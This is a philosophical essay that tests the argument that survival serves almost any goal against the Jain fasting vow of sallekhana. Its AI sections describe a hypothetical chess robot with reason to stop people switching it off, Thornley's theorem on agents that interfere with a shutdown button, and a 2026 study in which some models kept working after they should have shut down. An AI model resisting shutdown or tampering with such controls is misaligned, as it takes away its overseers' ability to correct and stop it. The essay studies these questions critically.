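Computer scientists and philosophers developed the argument that survival serves almost any goal mainly for artificial agents, because they wanted to predict how a very capable machine would behave without knowing its goals. The reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so it should also apply to people, and sallekhana can therefore serve as a test of it.

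### The chess robot and the general claim

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early version of this argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share a few "drives", including drives to improve themselves, acquire resources and protect themselves from harm. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

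Omohundro's usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), its utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The function includes nothing about staying switched on, but the robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some adults at his lectures objected angrily.

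The word "drive" misleadingly suggests an urge like hunger. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although people with very different goals all have a reason to do it. Similarly, a chess robot that protects itself is better understood as acting on a reason than on an urge like fear.

Bostrom turned the argument into a general claim, instrumental convergence. He calls something a convergent instrumental value if having it would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

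Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal that extends some way into the future has a reason to make sure it survives, because if it is still around then, it will often be able to do things that make success more likely. An artificial agent might place no final value on its own survival, but Bostrom thinks that under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still care about surviving "to some degree", as a means to its goal.

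An agent whose goal will be settled in the next five minutes has a reason to survive only that long. There are also goals that survival doesn't serve, and supporters of the argument have long acknowledged some of them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the less capable one might conclude that it should destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. It also mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

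### How much survival is worth

We can put a number on the value of survival as a means. Suppose an elderly linguist's only goal is that someone completes her dictionary of a dying language. If she lives another two years, the probability that the dictionary gets done is 0.9. If she dies now, it is 0.2, because a colleague might finish the work from her notes. If a finished dictionary has a utility of 1 and an unfinished one has 0, the expected utility of living is 0.9 and that of dying is 0.2. Survival is therefore worth 0.7, or seven-tenths of what the finished dictionary is worth to her.

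Now suppose that she finishes the manuscript and hands it to a publisher. The only remaining danger is that the publisher goes bankrupt, which she can't affect, so the probability of success is 0.9 whether she lives or dies. Her survival no longer helps to get the dictionary published, though she would no doubt have other reasons to live.

The value of survival as a means to a goal is the value of the goal multiplied by how much survival raises the chance of achieving it. That value is negative if survival lowers the chance, as it may for a captured spy who wants only to keep a secret and might talk if he lives.

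In effect, then, Omohundro and Bostrom argue that this difference is positive for most goals in most situations. That is plausible because someone who wants a thing done will usually work for it more reliably than anyone else will. So survival is worth less when someone else would carry on the work. If the linguist had an apprentice as skilled and devoted as she is, her death would do little harm to the dictionary.

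Bostrom accepts this consequence and argues that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. A software agent that can copy itself exactly or move between machines loses little when one copy stops, provided the others keep pursuing the same goal. But if somebody changed its goal, it would keep running and work for something else. He suggests that in a population of such agents, continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival means. Humans tend to find this odd, he says, because survival is usually among our final goals.

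### Useful, rational and likely

Three claims about survival are easily confused: that it would be useful to have, that pursuing it is rational once an agent has counted the costs, and that most agents will in fact pursue it. Bostrom's definition moves from usefulness to what many agents are likely to do, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow). He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

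The linguist could face the same kind of choice about her life. Suppose she has a 0.5 chance of living long enough to finish the dictionary, and the probability that it gets done is 0.9 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. An operation would raise her chance of living long enough to 0.9 and the overall probability to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, so she should have it.

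But suppose the operation would also leave her too tired to work most days, so that even if she lived, her chance of success would be only 0.5. With the operation, the probability of success would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, which is lower than the 0.55 without it. She should refuse it for the dictionary's sake. Living would still help the dictionary, but the tiredness would lower her chance of success by more than the better odds of survival would raise it.

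Gallow reports the objection that such costs would be much lower for a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the agent's costs will be low is already assuming something about its desires. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to know nothing about those desires. It is less convincing about physical costs, since an agent that can do in a second what takes a human a year gives up less of almost anything by doing it.

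The claim that most agents will pursue survival is even harder to establish, because it depends on which agents exist, what they want and what situations they face. Gallow tests this claim because he thinks any argument that predicts disaster from artificial agents has to rely on a claim about behaviour.

### Drawing goals at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents those desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. The agent calculates an act's expected utility by multiplying each world's number by the probability of that world given the act and adding up the results. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

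His Proposition 1 states that if two acts have different expected consequences, then infinitely many possible desires favour the one and infinitely many favour the other. Suppose one act keeps an agent running and the other shuts it down. Some set of worlds must be more likely after the first act than after the second, say with probability 0.8 against 0.3. An agent that values those worlds at 1 and all others at 0 prefers to keep running, as does one that values them at 2 and the others at 0, or at 5 and the others at 3. There are infinitely many such pairs of values, and swapping the two values in any pair gives an agent that prefers to shut down.

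In an extreme case, an agent's only goal is its own death and it can die at once, so survival has no value to it as a means. Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping first to improve its mind or hoard resources would waste time.

Proposition 1 rules out any argument from rationality alone, with no assumption about desires, that an agent must try to stay alive. Gallow recognises that this does not refute instrumental convergence, since Bostrom never claimed that every agent will seek to survive. An agent that wants to die does not refute it either, because Bostrom could count that agent as an exception.

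To test the claim about likelihood, Gallow assigns probabilities to the agent's possible desires. He assumes that we have no more reason to expect the agent to like one world than another, that we think it is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and that how much it likes some worlds is no evidence of how much it likes the rest. Proposition 3 shows that, under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer one of any two acts as the other.

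Gallow concludes that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should not give better than even odds to its making choices that promote its survival. Any set of desires can be flipped around the average, so that the agent likes each world as much as it previously disliked it. The flipped desires are exactly as likely as the originals and reverse every preference between acts. Given a choice between an act that promotes its survival and one that doesn't, the agent is therefore equally likely to choose either.

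He does find that an agent with random desires leans towards acts with more predictable consequences, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He doubts that the first of these biases helps the case for survival, because a highly novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by living than by dying.

The bias towards keeping one's desires supports Bostrom's view that this is a more fundamental aim than survival. In Gallow's example, an agent will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, but it can first change its desires, in which case it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever prize it prefers. It is therefore comparing one outcome, changing and getting *a*, with the better of two others, not changing and getting *a* or not changing and getting *b*. If the three outcomes are equally likely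 to be the one it likes most, it keeps its desires two times in three.

### Do Gallow's models include survival?

A critic can object that Gallow's even odds come from a model of a one-off decision, which involves no real choice about survival. Bostrom argues that an agent should stay alive for the sake of what it can do later, but in a one-off decision the agent has nothing left to do afterward. Each world is a finished history, the agent cares directly about how it turns out, and survival is just one feature of some of these histories.

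The objection looks even stronger when we apply Gallow's own reasoning about later choices. Suppose that dying leads to one outcome, and surviving lets an agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the odds favour survival nine to one, without any assumption about what the agent wants. Gallow uses the same mechanism to explain why an agent tends to wait when taking a prize would end the game.

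He uses an example to argue that this does not mean an agent will favour survival. An agent can take a safe option, which certainly keeps it alive and ends the game, or a gamble with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives the gamble, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while every other plan begins with the gamble. If the plans are otherwise alike, an agent with random desires will probably gamble, so its tendency to keep more choices open puts its life at risk.

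The example shows that keeping options open is different from staying alive. A prisoner who risks his life to escape, for instance, gives up some safety to gain options. But the safe option in the example keeps the agent alive with nothing further to decide, which is unusual and leaves out the benefit of survival that Bostrom had in mind. In most ordinary situations, an agent has more choices if it stays alive than if it dies.

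Gallow might reply that the claim about "most ordinary situations" still needs proof. He assigned probabilities to desires but not to decisions, because he knows of no natural way to do so, and he says he therefore cannot tell how common each kind of decision is. This leaves a gap in both the case for convergence and the case against it.

### What an agent gives up by dying

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in a final outcome and death ends the agent's choices. Every plan for moving through the tree gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney says that an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can choose every lottery available in the other and at least one more.

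A dead agent can't act, so it is left with whatever happens without it. A living agent could presumably get the same odds of each outcome by doing nothing, and it has other options too. An agent that survives is therefore at least as well off by the standard of its own goals, and for some goals it is better off.

Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with the larger set of lotteries. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of goals is impossible and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can improve its prospects whatever it wants, it will almost certainly choose the larger. He thinks survival usually meets this stronger condition. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk or loss to survive.

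He admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". The weak point is the assumption that an agent can serve its goal as well by living and doing nothing as by dying. The captured spy can't, because his captors may make him talk. Ignatius of Antioch, who begged the Christians of Rome not to rescue him, couldn't have become a martyr by staying alive and doing nothing. Doing nothing is a good substitute for death only when the agent doesn't care about its own death as such and nobody else can use it while it lives.

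Tarsney also considers agents that care about their actions as well as the results, such as one with a strong aversion to seeking power. He accepts that no means would then be certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency could remain. The same reasoning would apply to agents with strong feelings either way about staying alive.

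A further limit, which Tarsney proves, is that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict, for all random goals, which one an agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then has an equal chance of each of the other three. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving one-sixth for each of the rest.

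Someone who would be happy with any outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which guarantees a good result, because the other situation offers only five chances in six of one. Someone who wants only one outcome should take the half chance of getting it, because ruling out an unwanted outcome leaves just one chance in three. We can't say which situation is more attractive without knowing which kind of person we are dealing with.

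People sometimes weigh a safer life with few options against a riskier one with more. Tarsney's result for survival holds best for a simpler choice, between living and dying with everything else equal. He also argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything. It may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up things people value, such as a quiet private life.

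Gallow and Tarsney both treat ignorance about an agent's goals as if the goals came from a random draw, but real agents don't get their goals that way. Evolution has given humans a strong wish to live, so a random draw underestimates how many of us want to survive. For artificial agents, the direction of the error is less clear. The researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and inferred that in some new situations it would very probably avoid shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). He observes that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even without having seen one before.

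### When death counts as zero

How far survival serves a goal also depends on how the agent values its own absence. The linguist's goal concerns the world both before and after her death, so she can compare the two. But some goals concern only what happens to the agent, so nothing after the agent is gone counts toward them.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this mathematically. Their agent learns by reinforcement, which means that at each step it acts, observes something and receives a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as possible over time. For such an agent, death means that no more observations arrive and it takes no more actions. No more rewards arrive either, so the value of dying works out at exactly zero. Whether the agent wants to live then depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. Leaving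 aside how it weighs the near future against the far future, the arithmetic for ten more steps of life is this:

- If each step brings a reward of 0.5, living is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is more than 0, so the agent avoids death.
- If each step brings a reward of −0.5, living is worth 10 × −0.5 = −5, which is less than 0, so the agent seeks death.

The second agent can have the same preferences as the first about everything it might do while alive. A designer can turn the first agent into the second by subtracting 1 from every reward. If one act earned 0.7 and another earned 0.5, they now earn −0.3 and −0.5, so the first act is still better by 0.2. Normally such a shift doesn't change how an agent behaves. It matters here because the value of death stays at zero while every reward falls. Designers could avoid this by giving death its own reward and shifting it along with the rest.

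A person who wants to do as many good deeds as possible has a reason to live, since each further year brings more chances. If a person's only goal is to commit as few wrongs as possible, living longer can't help him, because he does no more wrong once he is dead. Any wrong he does in the extra years makes his total worse. The two might behave the same way from day to day, even though survival serves only the first person's goal. Few people have only the second goal, since most also want to do some good.

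Martin and colleagues warn against assuming that every agent would behave like theirs. Their agent is an idealization that no computer could run, and its designers could make it treat death differently. Still, their proof shows that "almost any goal" doesn't include every goal a designer might write down. Whether such an agent tries to survive can depend on a seemingly minor detail, where its reward scale starts.

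They also found that their ideal agent can become overconfident about its safety. An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its surroundings are learns from experience, but only from occasions it survived. The more risks it survives, the more confident it becomes that it was never in danger. So even when survival would serve its goals, an agent may stop protecting itself because it has come to believe it is safe.

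### More than one goal

The chess robot and the linguist each had a single goal. Thorstad's main objection to the argument is that agents may have several goals, and that survival can serve one while damaging another. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight it gives each.

A journalist might be held by captors who offer to release him if he names his source. He wants to publish his story and protect the source. If he gives the name and lives, the story has a 0.9 probability of appearing, but he fails to protect the source. If he refuses, his captors will kill him, but the source will be safe and there is a 0.2 probability that a colleague publishes the story. If he values each goal at 1, giving the name scores 0.9 and refusing scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so he should refuse. If he values protecting the source only half as much as publishing the story, refusing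 scores 0.7, so he should give the name.

In both versions survival is worth 0.7 to the story, and that number alone isn't enough to predict what the journalist would do. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim that survival would matter "to some degree", since the journalist has something to lose either way. But the claim is so modest that we can predict little about behaviour from it unless we also know how strong the competing reasons are.

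A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 seems to allow a firmer prediction. In Thorstad's account, it concerns an agent that knows somebody may press a button that shuts it down. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed.

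We can check this with the linguist's numbers. Suppose an artificial agent has a 0.9 chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 0.2 chance if it shuts down. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5, and it reaches its goal with probability 0.55. If it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, that probability rises to 0.83, and if it raises the chance of a press to 0.9, the probability falls to 0.27. So it interferes to make a press less likely. If the 0.9 and 0.2 were swapped, it would try to get the button pressed.

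Most of the assumptions are standard requirements of consistent choice. For example, if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. The agent also plans by first working out what it would choose later. The controversial assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If it did care about tampering, it might leave the button alone even when tampering would help it reach its goal.

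Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent does with a preference it already has. It doesn't show how many agents prefer to keep running, so it can't establish that survival serves most goals, although Thorstad grants that many agents plausibly think they can do more good by continuing. The theorem does show when an agent that finds survival useful will also pursue it. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that even slightly prefers the results of continuing will interfere with being shut down, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything else it cares about to do so.

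Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it covers the situation that matters most, when someone has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but when Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to shut down when asked.

A request to stop could change an agent's preference in two ways. It could be evidence, because the people asking may know of some harm that the agent would cause by continuing. The request could also matter directly to an agent that cares about respecting what people want, so that it would not be indifferent to whether it had tampered with the shutdown button after being told to stop. Thorstad acknowledges that Thornley expects it to be hard to train an agent either to agree fully with human wishes or to be specifically averse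 to tampering. But he thinks it is a large step from there to an agent that cares so little about human wishes that it ignores an urgent request.

Thorstad also describes a method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues developed from Thornley's work for building agents that don't try to extend their lives. They train an agent to have no preference between a short life and a long one, and to do as well as it can in whichever it gets. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a game that ends after two moves unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learning agent presses the button and gets more coins, while Cullen's kind of agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one.

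If such agents work as intended, they pursue goals without pursuing survival as a means. But the trainers had to remove the connection between the two deliberately, as Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" would lead us to expect. Thorstad objects to what the agents give up. Even when the longer game offers far more coins, the agent forgoes it half the time, although a longer life would have helped it do what it was built for.

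Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen current AI models accept being shut down. They found that some of the most capable models often kept working after they should have shut down, and concluded that such resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad finds the same results mostly reassuring, because clear instructions reduced the resistance to almost nothing in all but one model. He also thinks a single task with no serious harm at stake is weak evidence about catastrophic cases.

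## Does the Jain case count against that expectation?

Sallekhana looks like an exception to the claim that survival serves almost any goal, because a Jain who fasts until death gives up survival for the sake of a goal. A defender of the claim could reply that the Jain believes in an eternal soul and so never gives up survival in the sense that matters to him, or that his goal concerns how he lives and dies, so more life can spoil it after a certain point. The vow also forbids wanting death, which suggests that he does not prefer death at all. Jain texts give some support to each of these readings.

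### Does the believer give up only the body?

Nagarajaiah's seminar paper *Pacchakkhāṇa leading to Sallehaṇā* (2016) argues that because everyone wants to live, and the body is transient while the soul is permanent, the soul deserves more care than the body. On this view, a person under the vow wants to survive as much as anyone else does, and cares for the soul because it is the part of him that can. Chapple's *A Jain Ethic for the End of Life* similarly describes the fast as a way to guarantee a better life in the next birth. Believers expect that better life, but a Jain who fasts out of longing for it commits one of the vow's transgressions.

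A Jain whose soul moves to another body seems to be in a similar position to Bostrom's software agent, which loses little when one of its copies stops, but the soul's projects don't move with it so easily. In the story that the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive reprints, Ananda made his renunciations for "as long as I live", so they ended when he died, but he kept a soul with less karma on it. His progress survived after his work stopped, like that of the linguist who dies and leaves good notes.

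Liberation doesn't fit Bostrom's argument either. A liberated soul exists forever, but it has nothing left to achieve, so its survival can't be a means to a further goal.

Jain rules also protect the body far more than we would expect if only the soul's survival mattered, since a healthy monk would then lose nothing by starting the fast tomorrow. In a passage of the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* that both Bhargav and *Mrutyu Mahotsav*, a book on the vow, quote, Sivarya rules out the fast for a monk who has many years of saintly life ahead of him and faces no famine, incurable disease or sudden cause of death. He writes that anyone who wants to end his life while his body still allows him to keep the rules "falls from the true Path".

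The hope of a better birth can't by itself explain the fast, because a monk who could die well at forty can expect at least as much from dying well at eighty, after forty more years of wearing away karma. He has a reason to die sooner only if he might otherwise lose what he has gained, for example by breaking his vows. Belief in the soul therefore explains why breaking a vow would harm him so much, but not why he should die at one time rather than another.

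### Can more life spoil the goal?

A concert pianist may want never to perform badly in public. While she plays well, each concert improves her record. When her hands begin to fail, the next concert is more likely to spoil that record than improve it, so she retires, and she can still enjoy the rest of her life. A Jain monk can't retire from his vows, because eating, walking and even breathing can injure other beings.

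Sivarya's list of people who may take the vow makes sense if the goal is of this kind. In Nagarajaiah's translation, it includes people suffering from disease, famine or failing senses, but also a monk lost in a dense forest and anyone who faces a person "capable of destroying one's virtue", even a relative or friend. Some are dying and others are healthy, but all are likely to break their vows if they go on living.

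We can see how such a goal affects the value of survival by imagining an agent whose only aim is to keep a rule unbroken. Each further period of existence is worth 1 to the agent if the rule holds and −10 if it breaks. Ceasing to exist is worth 0, as death is for the agents that Martin and colleagues studied, because the agent then neither gains nor loses anything. If the chance of the rule breaking in the next period is *p*, the expected utility of going on is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*.

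- If the chance of a breach is 2%, going on is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, so the agent should go on.
- If the chance is 20%, going on is worth 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2, so the agent should stop.

The two options are equally good when the chance of a breach is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Below that threshold, survival serves the agent's final goal, so the agent has a reason to protect itself, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. Above it, the agent has the same final goal, but survival no longer serves it, so the agent has no reason to survive. Someone who had watched the agent only in its early years might wrongly conclude that it would always try to survive.

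The threshold depends on how bad a breach is. The agent should stop once the chance of a breach passes 1 in 101 if the loss from a breach is 100, but only once it passes one half if the loss is 1.

The agent also has to look more than one period ahead. Suppose the chance of a breach is 20% now but will fall to 2% for the ten periods after that. If the agent can continue after a breach, going on is worth −1.2 + 10 × 0.78 = 6.6, so it should continue through the bad period. This is why it matters so much whether a condition is curable. A sick monk who is likely to recover also has good periods ahead.

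HereNow4U's *07.17 Māranāntīkim Sanlekhanā Joshitā*, a modern commentary on the *Tattvartha Sutra*, has a different condition. It allows the vow to a person who feels that he has accomplished everything he wanted in life and has no purpose in prolonging it. In the sum, a further period is then worth 0 even if the rule holds. A 2% chance of a breach makes going on worth 0.98 × 0 − 0.02 × 10 = −0.2, so even a very small risk favours the fast. Sivarya would probably have rejected this condition, because he valued further years of saintly life in themselves. It is also much easier to abuse, since a depressed person may believe that he has no purpose left.

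Every human being has more than one aim, so Thorstad's point that survival may serve one goal and damage another applies here too. If each further period also allowed the agent to do work worth 2 to it, continuing at a 20% risk would be worth −1.2 + 2 = 0.8, and the agent should continue. Samantabhadra's teacher seems to have reasoned this way when he refused him permission to fast.

### Where the sum goes wrong about the doctrine

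The sum adds up good and bad periods, but Sivarya thought the last hour mattered more than everything before it. To represent his view, suppose the agent wants only to be in the right state when it ends. Its chance of this is 0.5 now and would rise to 0.8 with ten more periods of training. After that its faculties begin to fail, and the chance drops to 0.4. The agent therefore gains 0.3 by living through the training and loses 0.4 by living on afterwards.

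This version better explains Ananda's decision, since he took the vow while he still had what he called "the vigor and energy of faith". It also explains why Sivarya could threaten endless rebirth without urging young monks to die. He most feared dying badly, and someone who dies early is less prepared for death. If he had thought living was the worst danger, the threat of endless rebirth would have been a reason to die at once.

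Both versions make survival a means up to a point, but both fail to match the Jain case in two ways. An agent that stops too early only misses a gain, which is 0.78 in the first version, whereas a Jain who takes the vow too early has done wrong. The agent can also recalculate in every period, but a Jain who has taken the final vow may not change course even if he recovers.

Dying is also much harder for a person than stopping is for the agent. Soni reports that Sivarya expected the dying person to feel physical and mental pain, lose his balance of mind and need help to recover it. Even then, a longing for reward could undo his efforts. An accurate calculation would have to include the chance of failing during the fast.

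Finally, an agent whose sum is −1.2 prefers stopping to going on, so it would stop as soon as it could. In sallekhana, by contrast, wanting death to come quickly is a transgression.

### Does the vow forbid preferring death?

The rule against longing for life or death clearly excludes the kind of agent Gallow describes, whose only goal is its own death. That agent would want to die whether or not its vows were in danger.

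The rule can't forbid every wish to live, because the sick monk who eats again to gain time for penance must want to live at least as a means. The Jain lists of transgressions apply to someone already under the vow. By then, living longer no longer helps him reach his goal, so the wish to live that the rule condemns must be a wish for life as an end.

A Jain who is indifferent to life and death could still be an exception to Bostrom's claim. Without wanting death itself, he can choose a course in which he keeps his vows and dies, just as the merchant can save his goods without wishing his storehouse to collapse. Bostrom's claim is about whether survival helps an agent reach its goal, and survival can stop helping even if the agent never comes to want death.

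Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between a short life and a long one, and those agents are indifferent from the start. A Jain monk resembles them only after he has taken the vow, when he may neither hurry death nor try to delay it.

Jains have not always followed the rule. In one story Soni retells, the brahmin Somasharma becomes a monk but can't learn a single letter of the alphabet. When his teacher doubts that he can keep up the discipline, he loses interest in his body and wants to die. Another teacher shows him how to die well, and he is reborn as a great god. The storyteller doesn't criticise his wish to die, and warns that this isn't the standard case only because Somasharma had not prepared.

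Inscriptions raise similar doubts. Nagarajaiah describes how Shantaladevi, queen of the Hoysala king Vishnuvardhana in southern India, died under the vow in March 1131. When her mother, Macikabbe, heard the news, she decided to give up her own life and took the vow before three famous teachers. Grief may well have been part of her reason. The doctrine describes someone who wants neither life nor death, but some of the people Jains have honoured for the fast may not have fit that description.

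### Does belief take away the wish to live?

If belief in an eternal soul removed the wish to live, people who hold it should be less afraid of death and more willing to give up time alive. Nobody seems to have tested this on Jains. According to Jain Avenue, few people under the vow are able or willing to answer questions. The closest evidence comes from a study of other religions that was designed to test a different belief.

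Buddhists teach that no self persists through a person's life, and that we fear death because we imagine one does. The British philosopher Derek Parfit also denied that there is a unitary, enduring self and argued that accepting this should reduce the fear of death. But whether the belief consoles people is an empirical question, as *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out in discussing Parfit's idea.

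In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) surveyed five groups about the self and fear of death: Hindus from around Varanasi, lay Tibetan Buddhists in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Tibetan monastics from two monasteries in India, and Americans, nearly all Christian or nonreligious. They expected the monastics to have the weakest belief in a persisting self and so to fear death least.

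The researchers first asked 520 people what they believed about the self. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how similar they would be to their present selves after a week, a year and five years, and from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that some core of the self stays the same throughout life. The researchers then gave 1,585 people a 31-item questionnaire on what frightened them about dying in a year's time. Four items concerned self-annihilation, such as the "loss and destruction of the self".

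In a third task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and owned one dose of a medicine. They could take it and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same illness. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain rising from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many people kept the medicine every time.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
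|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied the persisting self most firmly, as Nichols and colleagues had expected, but they feared its destruction far more than anyone else did. Thirty Buddhist scholars who were asked how a good Buddhist should answer averaged 2.23 on the same scale. The monastics were also the least willing to give up six months of their own lives. Yet 95% of them had said that the absence of a persisting self was a reason not to fear death.

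The researchers suspect that the monastics accept the doctrine without having absorbed it. Like everyone else, they remember their past and imagine their future, which gives them a strong sense of being one person from birth to death. The doctrine may have weakened only their belief in a self that continues from one life to the next. If so, the monastics expect death to end the only self they really believe in. Buddhists distinguish a mistaken view of the self, which argument can correct, from an innate clinging to it, which only long meditation can remove.

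According to the study's abstract, the monastics showed greater fear of death than any other group, but that is true only of the four items on self-annihilation. On the whole questionnaire, their scores were indistinguishable from those of most other groups. The researchers acknowledge that none of their participants was a long-term meditator and that they studied only one Buddhist tradition.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the questions. Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a reassurance about death, although as a group they believed strongly in a core self. The scales also ran in opposite directions, with 1 meaning strong disagreement in the questions about the self and "totally correct" in the questions about fear. A monk who confused them would have reported strong fear when he felt little. But that mistake would probably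 have raised his other scores on the fear questionnaire too, and it can't explain why the monastics kept the medicine.

The Hindus' answers are more relevant to sallekhana than the monastics' because Hindus, like Jains, believe in a soul that stays the same from one life to the next. If that belief made death matter less, Hindus should have feared annihilation less than nonreligious Americans did and given away the medicine more often, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. This is weak evidence against the idea that belief in the soul is enough to remove the wish to live, because no Jains took part and imagining death within a year isn't the same as dying. Older Hindus and Americans feared annihilation less than younger ones, so age may account for some of the effect that people attribute to doctrine.

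Practice may matter more than belief. *Death and Happiness*, a study of Tibetan Buddhists who meditate as they die, describes practitioners who fear death and use that fear in their training. Researchers know little about how such training works. In *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*, Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022) noted a lack of research on whether brief mindfulness practice affects the fear of death.

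Jain teachers don't seem to have relied on belief alone to sustain the fast. Sivarya assigned forty-eight monks to a dying person, and four of them told him stories to strengthen his resolve and his distaste for the world. According to Soni, they were to avoid stories that set opposing viewpoints side by side, in case these confused the dying person. The teacher sat beside him and murmured doctrine into his ear. Sivarya probably wouldn't have asked for so much help if he had thought firm believers no longer wanted to live.

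### What one exception can show

A single case can refute the claim that survival serves every goal, but not the claim that it serves most goals. Gallow makes the same point about the exceptions he invents. To refute the weaker claim, a critic would have to show that goals like the Jain's are common and that agents who have them often pass the threshold.

Counting deaths won't settle this, because sallekhana accounts for perhaps one or two in a hundred Jain deaths, while far more Jains share the goal of wearing away karma. For most of them, in most situations, living longer serves that goal. Bostrom's claim covers a "wide range" of goals and situations, and on this evidence even the Jain goal falls within that range until a person reaches the threshold for the fast.

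Rule-keeping goals may be fairly common, though. A doctor wants not to harm patients, a spy wants not to give away a secret, and designers of software agents write many prohibitions. But a prohibition usually limits how an agent pursues some other goal, such as the doctor's goal of curing people. An agent that must act to achieve another goal still has a reason to survive. The Jain case is unusual because the rule covers so much of life that a failing body can leave a person with almost no permitted way to keep living.

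The Jain case is still better evidence than a philosopher's invented agent, because real people have held such a goal, argued about it and acted on it. But many people take the vow in their last hours, when they have very little survival left to give up. Dying slightly sooner would do little harm to almost any goal, so these deaths hardly test the claim. The best tests are people like Shantisagara and Ananda, who might have lived for years, but such cases are much rarer than the annual counts suggest.

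Community support complicates even these cases, since a person may be acting on his community's goals as well as his own. Nagarajaiah retells the story of Nandimitra, an orphan who gathers firewood for one meal a day. After seeing a king feed a monk, he becomes one himself, thinking it an easy life. While he is fasting, increasingly important people come to offer him food, and the last is the king. Nandimitra decides that he owes this glory to his initiation and his fasting, so he fasts until death. Nagarajaiah tells the story to show that ordinary people may take the vow. It also suggests that a person could be fasting for honour, in which case the fast is little evidence about the goal of shedding karma.

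A person can have support and still make the choice himself. On Soni's account, Sivarya's monk decides for himself and then looks for a teacher to supervise him. He may want help because he expects to want something later that conflicts with what he wants now, like a man going out drinking who gives his car keys to a friend.

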